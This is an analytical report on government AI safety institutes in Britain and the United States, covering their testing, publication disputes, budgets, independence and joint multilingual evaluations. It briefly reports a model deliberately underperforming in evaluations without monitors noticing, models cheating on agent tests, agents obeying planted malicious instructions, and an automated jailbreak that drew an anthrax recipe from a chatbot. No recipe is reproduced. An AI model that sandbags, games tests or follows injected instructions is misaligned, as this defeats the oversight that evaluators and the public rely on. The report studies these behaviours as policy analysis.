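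A model could also hide its abilities. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so the result is not evidence that it does so unprompted. But a low score from such a model is weaker evidence of low ability than a low score from an earlier model. UK AISI has tested ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. If none of them is reliable, testers will have to depend more on what models do in long tasks, where a model may be able to fail on purpose but can't easily fake success.

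Tests also quickly become too easy. UK AISI keeps the low limit of 2.5 million tokens on its time-horizon tasks partly because, without it, the best models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. The institute had expected no public model to finish Zero Energy in 2026, but models solved it the first time testers used it. When every new model completes a range, testers can still use it to confirm that a danger exists, but not to tell whether the danger is growing.

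The largest uncertainty is how well these results carry over to the real world. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder. The testers had turned off one of Windows' built-in defences for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small and kept everything on site, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, gives some reason to think that a security team would matter. On its tests of long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on tasks that involved evading detection Astra scored 52%, essentially the same as its predecessor.

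UK AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' skill, because a larger budget or a human guide could make them more effective. It is less convincing about their chances against a real company, because the lack of defenders and the router error made the exercise easier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he also said that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations on their own. UK AISI plans to correct the router error and test the next version from two starting positions, one inside the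 network and one outside.

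## What happens to the findings

No law requires a developer or a minister to act on what an institute finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* makes this point about the American institute, and it also applies to the British one. A finding has an effect only if someone who receives it decides to use it. The developer may repair a fault, officials may issue a warning or restrict a model, outsiders may read a published report, and people writing technical guidance may draw on the testers' experience.

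The response to a finding depends largely on what kind it is. If testers get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, the company can try to fix the safeguards that failed. If they find that a model is very good at breaking into networks, there may be no fault to fix, and people can only restrict the model or prepare for its effects.

### Repairs by developers

In spring 2026 four UK AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute passes such results to the company concerned. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". Davies is well placed to know, but he naturally thinks his team's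 work is useful, and the article does not describe a particular fix.

The two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 are better evidence, because OpenAI admitted the fault, credited the institute, and said it fixed the problem within one business day of the testers' report. But ChatGPT Agent was already on sale, so the finding improved the product without affecting its release.

Developers also mention institutes in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The lists don't establish that the vulnerabilities were fixed, and CAISI may have found some that aren't listed, because some of its testing takes place in classified environments.

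UK AISI's red team now needs hours to defeat safeguards that it once defeated in minutes. This is consistent with companies acting on its reports, but they also employ their own red teams, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two effects.

In the United States, developers may not hear about every finding. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) explains that President Trump's June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when developers and researchers may see the results of the agency's classified cyber tests. There may be good reasons to withhold some results, but developers cannot fix weaknesses they don't know about.

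### Warnings to ministers and security agencies

British officials have used UK AISI's findings quickly and in public. The government's open letter to business leaders cited the institute's results on Mythos Preview within about a week, and Andy Burnham based his November appeal for an international agreement on a letter from the institute's directors. The findings changed what the government told people, but it is much harder to establish whether the open letter led any company to repair its systems, and Burnham's appeal has not yet produced an agreement.

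Personal connections help, because a tester who already knows the people responsible for defending power stations does not have to persuade strangers that a result is serious. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also served as the prime minister's adviser on AI, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director until 2026, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer also reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators.

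CAISI had a chance to influence a much bigger decision in June, when the United States restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Chris Fall, then the director, reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. According to Transformer, these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access.

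This account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and a briefing can affect a decision even if nobody mentions it afterwards. Still, if CAISI's results had been decisive, officials would probably have cited them when defending such a disruptive measure.

### How the two institutes publish

UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. It published findings on GPT-5.5 the same spring and on two Chinese open-weight models in July. That month it also announced that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way once Moonshot released the weights. But according to The Indian Express, the institute keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

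CAISI used to publish detailed assessments too, mainly of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A business could use the first result when choosing a model. Publishing the report also served the administration's purposes, since Howard Lutnick used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

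### The halt of June 2026

*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a 9 June Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that administration officials told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its assessments of models. People familiar with the matter said Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The explanation given was that publication would pause while the administration implemented the order Trump had signed the week before. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, responded that the entire administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross.

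Some officials saw a struggle for control behind the stated reason. They thought the order had directed a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing, and that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. According to the same report, CAISI had also followed White House instructions to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The concern about secrets and the desire for control could both be real.

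The stated reason has become less convincing over time. The order's deadline for a voluntary testing framework passed at the start of August, and MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* cites an Axios report that the White House had met it. The Associated Press nevertheless reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Unless implementation continues long after the framework is designed, the temporary pause had become normal practice.

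The halt was only partial. CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. In July, CAISI and the British institute jointly released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July but did not plan to release its weights until later that month, so defenders could read about its hacking skills before attackers could download it. The institutes also disclosed how leading American models had performed on the same tasks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* shows.

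These exceptions suggest that the administration objected more to publishing about unreleased American models, or about subjects it considered sensitive, than to publishing in general. They also mean that the Associated Press's description is slightly too broad.

### Questions from Congress

The first objection came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator, who wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure and welcomed the NSA's expertise. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

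In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick for the specific justification for blocking the assessments, removing information about the testing agreements, and ousting Collin Burns and Fall (Khanna 2026, *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*). He was particularly concerned about propaganda. Press reports had said CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on content manipulation, although Trump's AI Action Plan directed the institute to study this and publish "as appropriate". Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future models for content manipulation, how the department would respond to Kimi K3's weak safeguards, and how it would measure the risks from Chinese open-weight models without a permanent director. He wanted answers by 1 September.

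He had reason to expect a long wait. *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) quotes Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complaining in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covers the whole department, and it suggests that minority-party members can do little to make Lutnick explain what happens to CAISI's reports.

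Five Democratic senators had asked a broader question on 3 August about how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The White House had still not published its testing framework in October, when *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on the party's continuing efforts. The office of the national cyber director also refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

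### How much to publish

Some findings have to stay secret, at least until the developer has fixed the problem. A detailed account of how testers got a recipe for anthrax, for example, would help people who want to make it. A government may also want to know what a model can do before others find out. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secret framework partly on the grounds that early knowledge of a model's capabilities could be strategically valuable for both offensive and defensive cyber operations.

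This argument is coherent, but it also shows why outsiders may not trust a security agency to decide what to publish. An agency that wants to exploit a software weakness has less reason to warn the people exposed to it. If CAISI finds that a new model can take over a common type of router, the NSA may prefer to keep the finding secret, even though a hospital that owns one of the routers needs to know as soon as possible.

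Secrecy might also encourage developers to be candid, although the record so far gives this argument little support. A company might refuse to provide a version without safeguards, or to discuss its own doubts about a model, if it expected the details to be published soon afterwards. But UK AISI has published critical findings for more than two years, and companies have continued to give it models, apart from the interruption that the White House reportedly requested. OpenAI spoke to officials about preserving CAISI's power at the time of the halt and publicly asked for the institute to have more resources. Developers can also benefit from a favourable assessment, but only if it is published.

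The main argument for openness is that other people can check the work. Readers of the Mythos Preview report could see that the simulated company had no defenders, and discount the result. They could not have done this with a secret test, even if the testers had been just as careful. Semafor concedes that the public would not accept secret methods for approving medicines or testing the safety of cars, but argues that the science of AI safety is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. That is a good reason not to issue certificates, but immature methods need outside criticism more than established ones do.

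The senators also made a commercial argument. CyberScoop quotes their warning that even justified interventions can do broader harm if the decisions are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". Customers who fear losing an American model overnight may choose a Chinese one they can run themselves. As evidence, the senators cited a Chinese AI company whose share price nearly doubled while Anthropic was under export controls. The worry is reasonable, but the example is weak evidence because share prices rise for many reasons.

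The British practice seems better. An institute can publish what it tested, how the model performed and how uncertain the result is, while sharing the working attack only with the developer and the security agencies. It can also delay publication for a few days while the flaw is fixed. Some cases are harder, especially in biology, where just knowing that an approach works may help an attacker. Those cases justify withholding particular findings, but not halting publication in general.

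### From a test to a standard

A finding can also outlast the model it concerns if testers turn it into advice about method. CAISI's staff noticed models cheating on tests of AI agents, and in December 2025 they published the problem and the lessons they had learned, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. Other evaluators can use such advice immediately, but it becomes a standard only if many organisations agree on a common procedure.

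NIST usually publishes a draft, invites comments and revises the text. A national standards body may then propose something similar to the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where national delegations have equal votes. Most standards are voluntary, but they can become binding if a legislature or regulator refers to them, as the European Union plans to do under its AI Act.

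Fort (2024) explains why institutes might help develop international standards in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. ISO and IEC respond to proposals from their members instead of setting their own agenda. They typically revise a standard every five years, which is a long time in AI, and charge for access to most of the texts. Institutes have recent experience of testing, can bring together domestic companies and researchers, and do not depend on selling documents.

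Fort proposes three models of cooperation and compares them on responsiveness (whether the work keeps pace with the technology), legitimacy (whether enough countries and interests take part for others to trust the result) and expertise. The first brings together the ten countries and the European Union that signed a declaration at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The second adds China, and the third uses the much broader membership of the ISO and IEC committee.

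| Model of cooperation | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

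Fort would have the smaller group of like-minded countries decide how capable a model must be at designing pathogens before its developer adds stronger safeguards, because that decision requires agreement on how much risk is tolerable. An emergency plan for a model that has escaped its developer's control requires less agreement about values, and China's participation would be worth some delay.

Fort argues that governments could use all three models at once, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. This is sensible, but interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, is a strange example for the global model. NIST's own plan, which Fort cites, lists interpretability among the subjects that still need basic scientific work, and a slow committee with relatively little expertise is unlikely to supply it. The first model also depends on the United States acting as one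 partner among several, but NIST lists "US dominance" of international standards among the American institute's goals.

Since 2024, American guidance has advanced faster than international standards. NIST has published AI 800-3, which argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results, and would help anyone trying to interpret a result such as three successes in ten attempts. It has also published AI 800-4, which reviews how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a further draft on how organisations can design their own evaluations in four stages. The draft was open for comments until 6 October.

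NIST also launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen in training. Its first subject is image analysis in fields such as quantum science (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*), which is not closely related to the dangers that worry governments most. CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, may have more immediate effects. It provides for evaluation when the government chooses models for USAi, its shared AI platform. A buyer can give test results consequences without new regulation by declining to buy products that do badly.

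Some findings never reached the guidance. MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reports that researchers at a two-day NIST exercise in October 2024 found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, as well as weaknesses in NIST's guidance on generative AI. The study was finished near the end of the Biden administration, but NIST did not release it, so companies kept using guidance that NIST knew had problems. The reported reason was that the study might conflict with the new administration's policies.

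In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. CAISI's advice on cheating addresses a closely related problem, but it is still far from a procedure that everyone uses.

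### Whether a finding has delayed a release

There is no clear public case of a developer delaying a model because an institute's tests found a danger. The closest is GPT-5.6, where OpenAI limited public access after discussions with the Trump administration. Transformer describes the administration as delaying and then approving the model, but reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision, so the delay is better evidence of the White House's influence than of the institute's.

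The restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 interrupted access to models that Anthropic had already released. CAISI's tests may have informed the officials who imposed the restriction, but public evidence does not show that the tests changed their decision. Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public when UK AISI published its findings, which independently supported that decision.

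Institutes' findings have led developers to change products, as the repair to ChatGPT Agent shows, and have probably led to some changes before release. A company that strengthens a filter days before launch because of an institute's report may never mention it, so the public record probably understates this influence. Developers could make it much easier to judge by recording in their system cards what the institute found, what they changed, and whether the same attack still worked when retested.

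## Money, staff and independence

Checking whether a developer's fix has worked takes skilled people and computing time, and institutes differ widely in how much of each they can afford. UK AISI's annual budget is nearly nine times what Congress gives CAISI. Money alone doesn't make an institute independent, because the institute still needs companies to supply models and politicians to keep it running.

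### Budgets and headcounts

Figures for the smaller institutes are old or missing. The figures for Canada and Singapore come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, which called Japan's funding "unclear".

| Country | Budget | Period covered | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About £66 million a year | Financial year, as stated in mid-2026 | More than 100 (mid-2026) |
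| United States | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan | Fiscal years 2024 to 2026; the loan covers two years | Unclear; total staff under a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years, 2024 to 2029 | Unclear |
| Japan | Unclear | – | Unclear |
| South Korea | Unclear | – | Unclear |
| Singapore | S$50 million to set up the centre that became its institute | One grant, made in 2022 | Unclear |
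| Australia | Unclear | – | Unclear |

Press reports give other sums for Britain, which measure different things. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government granted the AI Security Institute £240 million in its June 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for several years. The institute put its funding at £66 million per financial year. At that rate, £240 million would last just over three and a half years, so the two figures are compatible.

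The largest figure, £360 million, seems to be a running total. It appeared without a breakdown in the May 2026 New York Times article that The Indian Express carried. The £100 million for the original taskforce and the £240 million come to £340 million, so the total probably covers all funding since 2023, including about £20 million from some other grant. The £240 million and the £120 million that ministers promised in October 2026 also add up to £360 million, but the newspaper published its figure five months before that promise. If October's money is all new, the total is now about £480 million.

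UK AISI's annual funding of £66 million, about $88 million, is nearly nine times CAISI's $10 million. Transformer puts the ratio at "almost six times" because it also counts half of a $10 million loan to CAISI from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. That brings CAISI's money for the year to about $15 million. Comparing the £360 million, about $480 million, with CAISI's $10 million would be misleading because the British figure covers several years.

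Congress might increase CAISI's funding. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would provide $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, and that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed it needed more. According to FedScoop, Obernolte withdrew an amendment for $100 million because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would require. Transformer's sources instead blamed a House rule that kept the bill under a $20 million ceiling. The bill would only authorise the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

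The headcounts are less certain. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, besides its policy, operations and strategy teams, while The Indian Express reports roughly 100 employees in total. The institute is more likely to be right about its technical staff, who numbered just over 30 in spring 2024. Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that CAISI employs a few dozen people.

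### Recruiting against company salaries

UK AISI cannot match what AI companies pay. Staff below its senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many have turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. One of its job adverts, *Technical Programme Manager, AISI*, offered between £85,000 and £135,000.

The AI Security Institute offers influence and experienced colleagues instead. Its *Software Engineer* advert promised mentorship and regular contact with former staff of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and described the institute as the best place to shape both AI development and government action. Early access to unreleased models must also appeal to researchers who would otherwise have to join a developer to see them. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, came to London after Harvard rather than take a technology job in San Francisco.

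Some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". Kratsios also told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and said that this requires money. A $10 million budget would pay about 50 people at the top British salary and leave nothing for computing or travel. Low pay is easier to accept when it is temporary, but testers on a temporary tour may expect to work for AI companies afterwards.

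Computing power is less of a problem in Britain. The AI Security Institute has priority access to the country's public AI computing and supercomputing programmes. It values these shared programmes at over £1.5 billion, but that sum is not money it can spend. The machines are most useful for studying open-weight models and for the institute's own research, because developers normally run their closed models on their own servers.

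### The British package of October 2026

In late October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million. Eastern Eye reports that the money is for testing and research, but does not give the number of years it covers. That would be £60 million a year over two years, or £30 million a year over four. The total is about four times everything CAISI received from Congress between 2024 and 2026, including the loan.

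The same package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and other treatments. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, according to the government's description, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Another £65 million will go to biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £130 million to cyber defence. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (the headline should read pounds), Reid (2026) saw a strategy of creating institutions outside existing departments to monitor and harness AI.

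OpenAI promised the lab £100 million in computing and model credits. Anthropic offered up to £100 million in model credits, along with technical support, and both companies will give the lab trusted access to their models. Credits are prepaid use of a company's products, so the lab cannot spend them on salaries, laboratory equipment or a competitor's model. They may also cost the companies much less than their face value. TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* noted that nobody had stated the conditions attached to the credits at the time of the announcement.

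The credits go to the lab, whose announced job is to use AI against disease. The conflict of interest is therefore smaller than if they had gone to UK AISI, which looks for faults in the donors' models. But the government needs frank reports from UK AISI on OpenAI and Anthropic, and it now also depends on both companies for a project that its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a "major new global institution".

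### Dependence on developers

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's judgment bends towards the industry it oversees. Institutes have no regulatory powers, but capture can still affect them, and it does not require bribery, threats or even a request. Suppose testers find a serious weakness in a company's model a week before its release. They know that the company can give them less time with its next model, or none, so they describe the weakness a little more gently than they otherwise would, perhaps without noticing.

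British ministers have been open about UK AISI's dependence on developers. According to Westminster Brief, one told the House of Lords that developers respected the institute very highly and that this was "why it has early access". In a February 2025 statement to Parliament, Kyle described the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they had chosen to work with UK AISI because its work was the best. That reason is harmless, but developers who can choose which institute tests their models could also choose the most lenient one.

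Governments want more from these companies than safe models. The UK government announced the institute's shift in focus to security in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. An official negotiating with a company over investment may not welcome a damaging report on its latest model.

Companies also help fund the institute's Alignment Project, which supports outside research on alignment. The project offers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Amazon, Anthropic and Canada's institute among its first partners. OpenAI later added £5.6 million, about a fifth of a fund that then exceeded £27 million, according to the UK government's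 *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The research is useful, might otherwise lack funding and is separate from the tests of OpenAI's products, but OpenAI now helps fund a flagship programme of a body that tests its models.

There is little sign so far that any of this has softened UK AISI's findings. The institute has reported major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and its one known loss of early access, in autumn 2026, apparently had more to do with the White House than with an offended developer. But outsiders see only the findings it publishes, so they cannot rule out subtler effects. Open-weight models avoid the access problem, since anyone can test them without the developer's permission.

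### Control by ministers and officials

Politicians can redirect an institute by rewriting its mandate, replacing its head or deciding what it may publish. The clearest example is from the United States, where officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models. No developer is known to have stopped an institute from publishing so effectively.

Choosing an institute's head can have a similar effect without an explicit order. Accounts of Collin Burns's short time at CAISI differ. Khanna, the congressman who asked the Commerce Department about it, wrote that officials ousted Burns four days into the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still completing the hiring formalities when the department chose Chris Fall instead. Either way, Burns's successors learned that technical skill would not protect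 them if their superiors changed their minds.

When Fall resigned in July, the Commerce Department expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the Associated Press found the post still vacant in November. An acting head who also runs all of NIST has less time to defend a small unit and less reason to argue with the White House over it.

British ministers narrowed their institute's remit in 2025 and reorganised the government around it in 2026, but they have not stopped it from publishing. When Andy Burnham abolished the institute's department, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such changes take 12 months, or three generations of frontier models. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that he asked for reassurance that the institute could keep its momentum. A reorganisation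 can weaken a technical body without anyone intending it, because staff spend the year on new contracts, systems and managers.

UK AISI's leaders have also been close to the government. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to GCHQ in August 2026. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur who had long advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Such people know how to get a minister's attention, as de Zoete's letter to Burnham in November showed. But Burnham welcomed the letter and used it to support his own policy, so it isn't evidence of what would happen to a warning that embarrassed him.

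Australia's new institute is even less formally independent of ministers. ABC News (2026) reported in May that it sits within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute's head, Kate Conroy, is the department's general manager for AI governance.

### Staff who move between institute and industry

UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led a team at OpenAI. Her experience helps the institute know what to ask developers and how they might avoid answering. But testers hired from AI companies may also share their former employers' assumptions, for example about which risks are worth measuring. Some join with shares in companies they will have to test, and those who hope to return to industry have a reason not to antagonize potential employers.

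Matt Clifford moved in the other direction. He advised the British prime minister on AI and now leads international affairs at Anthropic. He also intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how the government would prevent him from sharing commercially valuable information from ARIA, even unintentionally, and whether a conflict could ever be too serious to manage through recusal from particular decisions.

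Clifford was an adviser, not one of the institute's testers, and nobody has shown that he misused anything he learned. But someone who has advised a prime minister on AI knows how the government thinks about developers and may still know the people who make its decisions. In October he praised the Biosecurity Lab on behalf of Anthropic, one of the two companies that supply the lab's credits. The lab may well deserve the praise, but the public can reasonably wonder which of his roles shaped the relationship.

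A ban on hiring from industry would be a poor solution, because testers who had never worked on a frontier model might depend more on the companies' explanations.

### How institutes protect their independence

Rules on conflicts of interest work best when the conflict is financial. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a decision he calls "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and as of May 2026 its value could soon reach $900 billion. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in matters that affect their own finances, which should ordinarily keep a CAISI official with OpenAI shares away from tests of OpenAI's models. These measures do little about a tester who hopes to work for the company in three years. A waiting period before former testers can join a company they tested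 would help, but it would also make recruitment harder.

When an institute publishes its methods, outsiders can detect a biased test without knowing the testers' motives. UK AISI does this best. It publishes the design and limits of many tests and gives away much of the software it uses, including Inspect, a tool for running evaluations. CAISI has also published guidance on methods, but it has published few assessments since the June 2026 halt.

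Outside review is weaker. UK AISI has an advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio and national security specialists, and the Alignment Project has a separate board of experts. Board members can object to a bad research plan, but they don't audit the work. An auditor would choose some completed evaluations, read the full records, including unpublished ones, and check whether the conclusions followed. Parliament and Congress could ask for such an audit, but members of both have had trouble getting even meetings or answers.

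The British and Canadian institutes have the best protection against sudden cuts because their governments committed money for several years. Singapore's centre started with a set-up grant, but the Centre for Future Generations could not tell how much of it remained in 2024. The American CAISI depends on a vote in Congress every year, which makes it difficult to promise a researcher a three-year job or plan a test that takes two years to build.

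A government can fund an institute well and still change its remit. British ministers dropped work on bias in February 2025 and granted the institute £240 million four months later. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) reported that the money would come as the institute separated from the government and became an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. That separation seems not to have happened, because Burnham moved the institute to the Cabinet Office a year later.

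## How the institutes work together across borders

Ten governments set up the Network partly so that institutes that lack the resources to build every test themselves could share the work. Its members have run three joint tests and written a guide to good practice. They have learned a lot about how to measure AI models, but membership does not give them the right to examine any particular model.

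### From Seoul to San Francisco

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). It lists steps they might take together, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and building evaluations. The signatories declared only a "shared ambition to develop" a network, although the Atlantic Council and TIME both date the Network's creation to this summit.

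The Network began six months later in San Francisco, at a meeting hosted by the US commerce and state departments. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement but did not join, while Kenya joined without having signed.

In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), the members set four priorities:

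- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- testing, including joint exercises and common good practice;
- guidance, such as shared ways of interpreting test results;
- inclusion, meaning that countries at all levels of development should get information and technical tools.

The members qualified all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each government can decide for itself how much to share.

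### How a joint test works

In their second joint test, presented in Paris in February 2025, the members checked whether a model's safeguards still work when the user doesn't write in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage.

The institutes first chose about 700 prompts from three public collections. The prompts included both harmful and harmless requests, and covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

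Translators then put the prompts into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, and native speakers checked them. Translation software kept mixing Mandarin into the Cantonese, and some prompts no longer worked as tests in another country. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in 2016 in Canada, where the Cantonese annotators worked.

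Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages. Australia repeated the tests in Chinese and Japan repeated those in Japanese, to learn whether a different computing set-up would change the results. The other members mainly provided people who could read the answers, and did not run the tests.

A third model marked every answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and human annotators then marked the same answers. In one case, a user asked whether he could have the DNA tested from a named person's lock of hair, which he had. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The third model accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because so much practical detail seemed to encourage the user.

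Finally, the institutes compared the results across languages and checked the automated judge's marks against those given by people. Safeguards in every language came within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of those in English. But the judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of those in Telugu, a language of southern India, so it could hide a real difference between languages or create a false one.

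### What the three exercises found

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Languages | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | 14, in the multilingual test | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Presented February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards; hacking skills (Mistral Large only) | 10 for safeguards; English, Japanese and Korean for hacking | Singapore, with repeats by Australia and Japan; Britain for hacking |
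| Presented July 2025 | Four unnamed models, two in each strand | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents; hacking skills | 9 for fraud and leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia for hacking |

In a deliberately easy first exercise, three institutes gave Llama 3.1 the same school mathematics problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams exchanged code and read each other's transcripts to find out why the scores differed. They had set different limits on the length of answers and extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

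The reading test produced a larger gap for a different reason. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American team's test, 77.5 in the Singaporean team's and 73.3 in the British team's. Nobody had made a mistake, but the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions. Their score better reflects what the model can do with skilled prompting, and the British score better reflects what it does with simple instructions. A minister who saw only those two scores might conclude that the institutes had tested different models.

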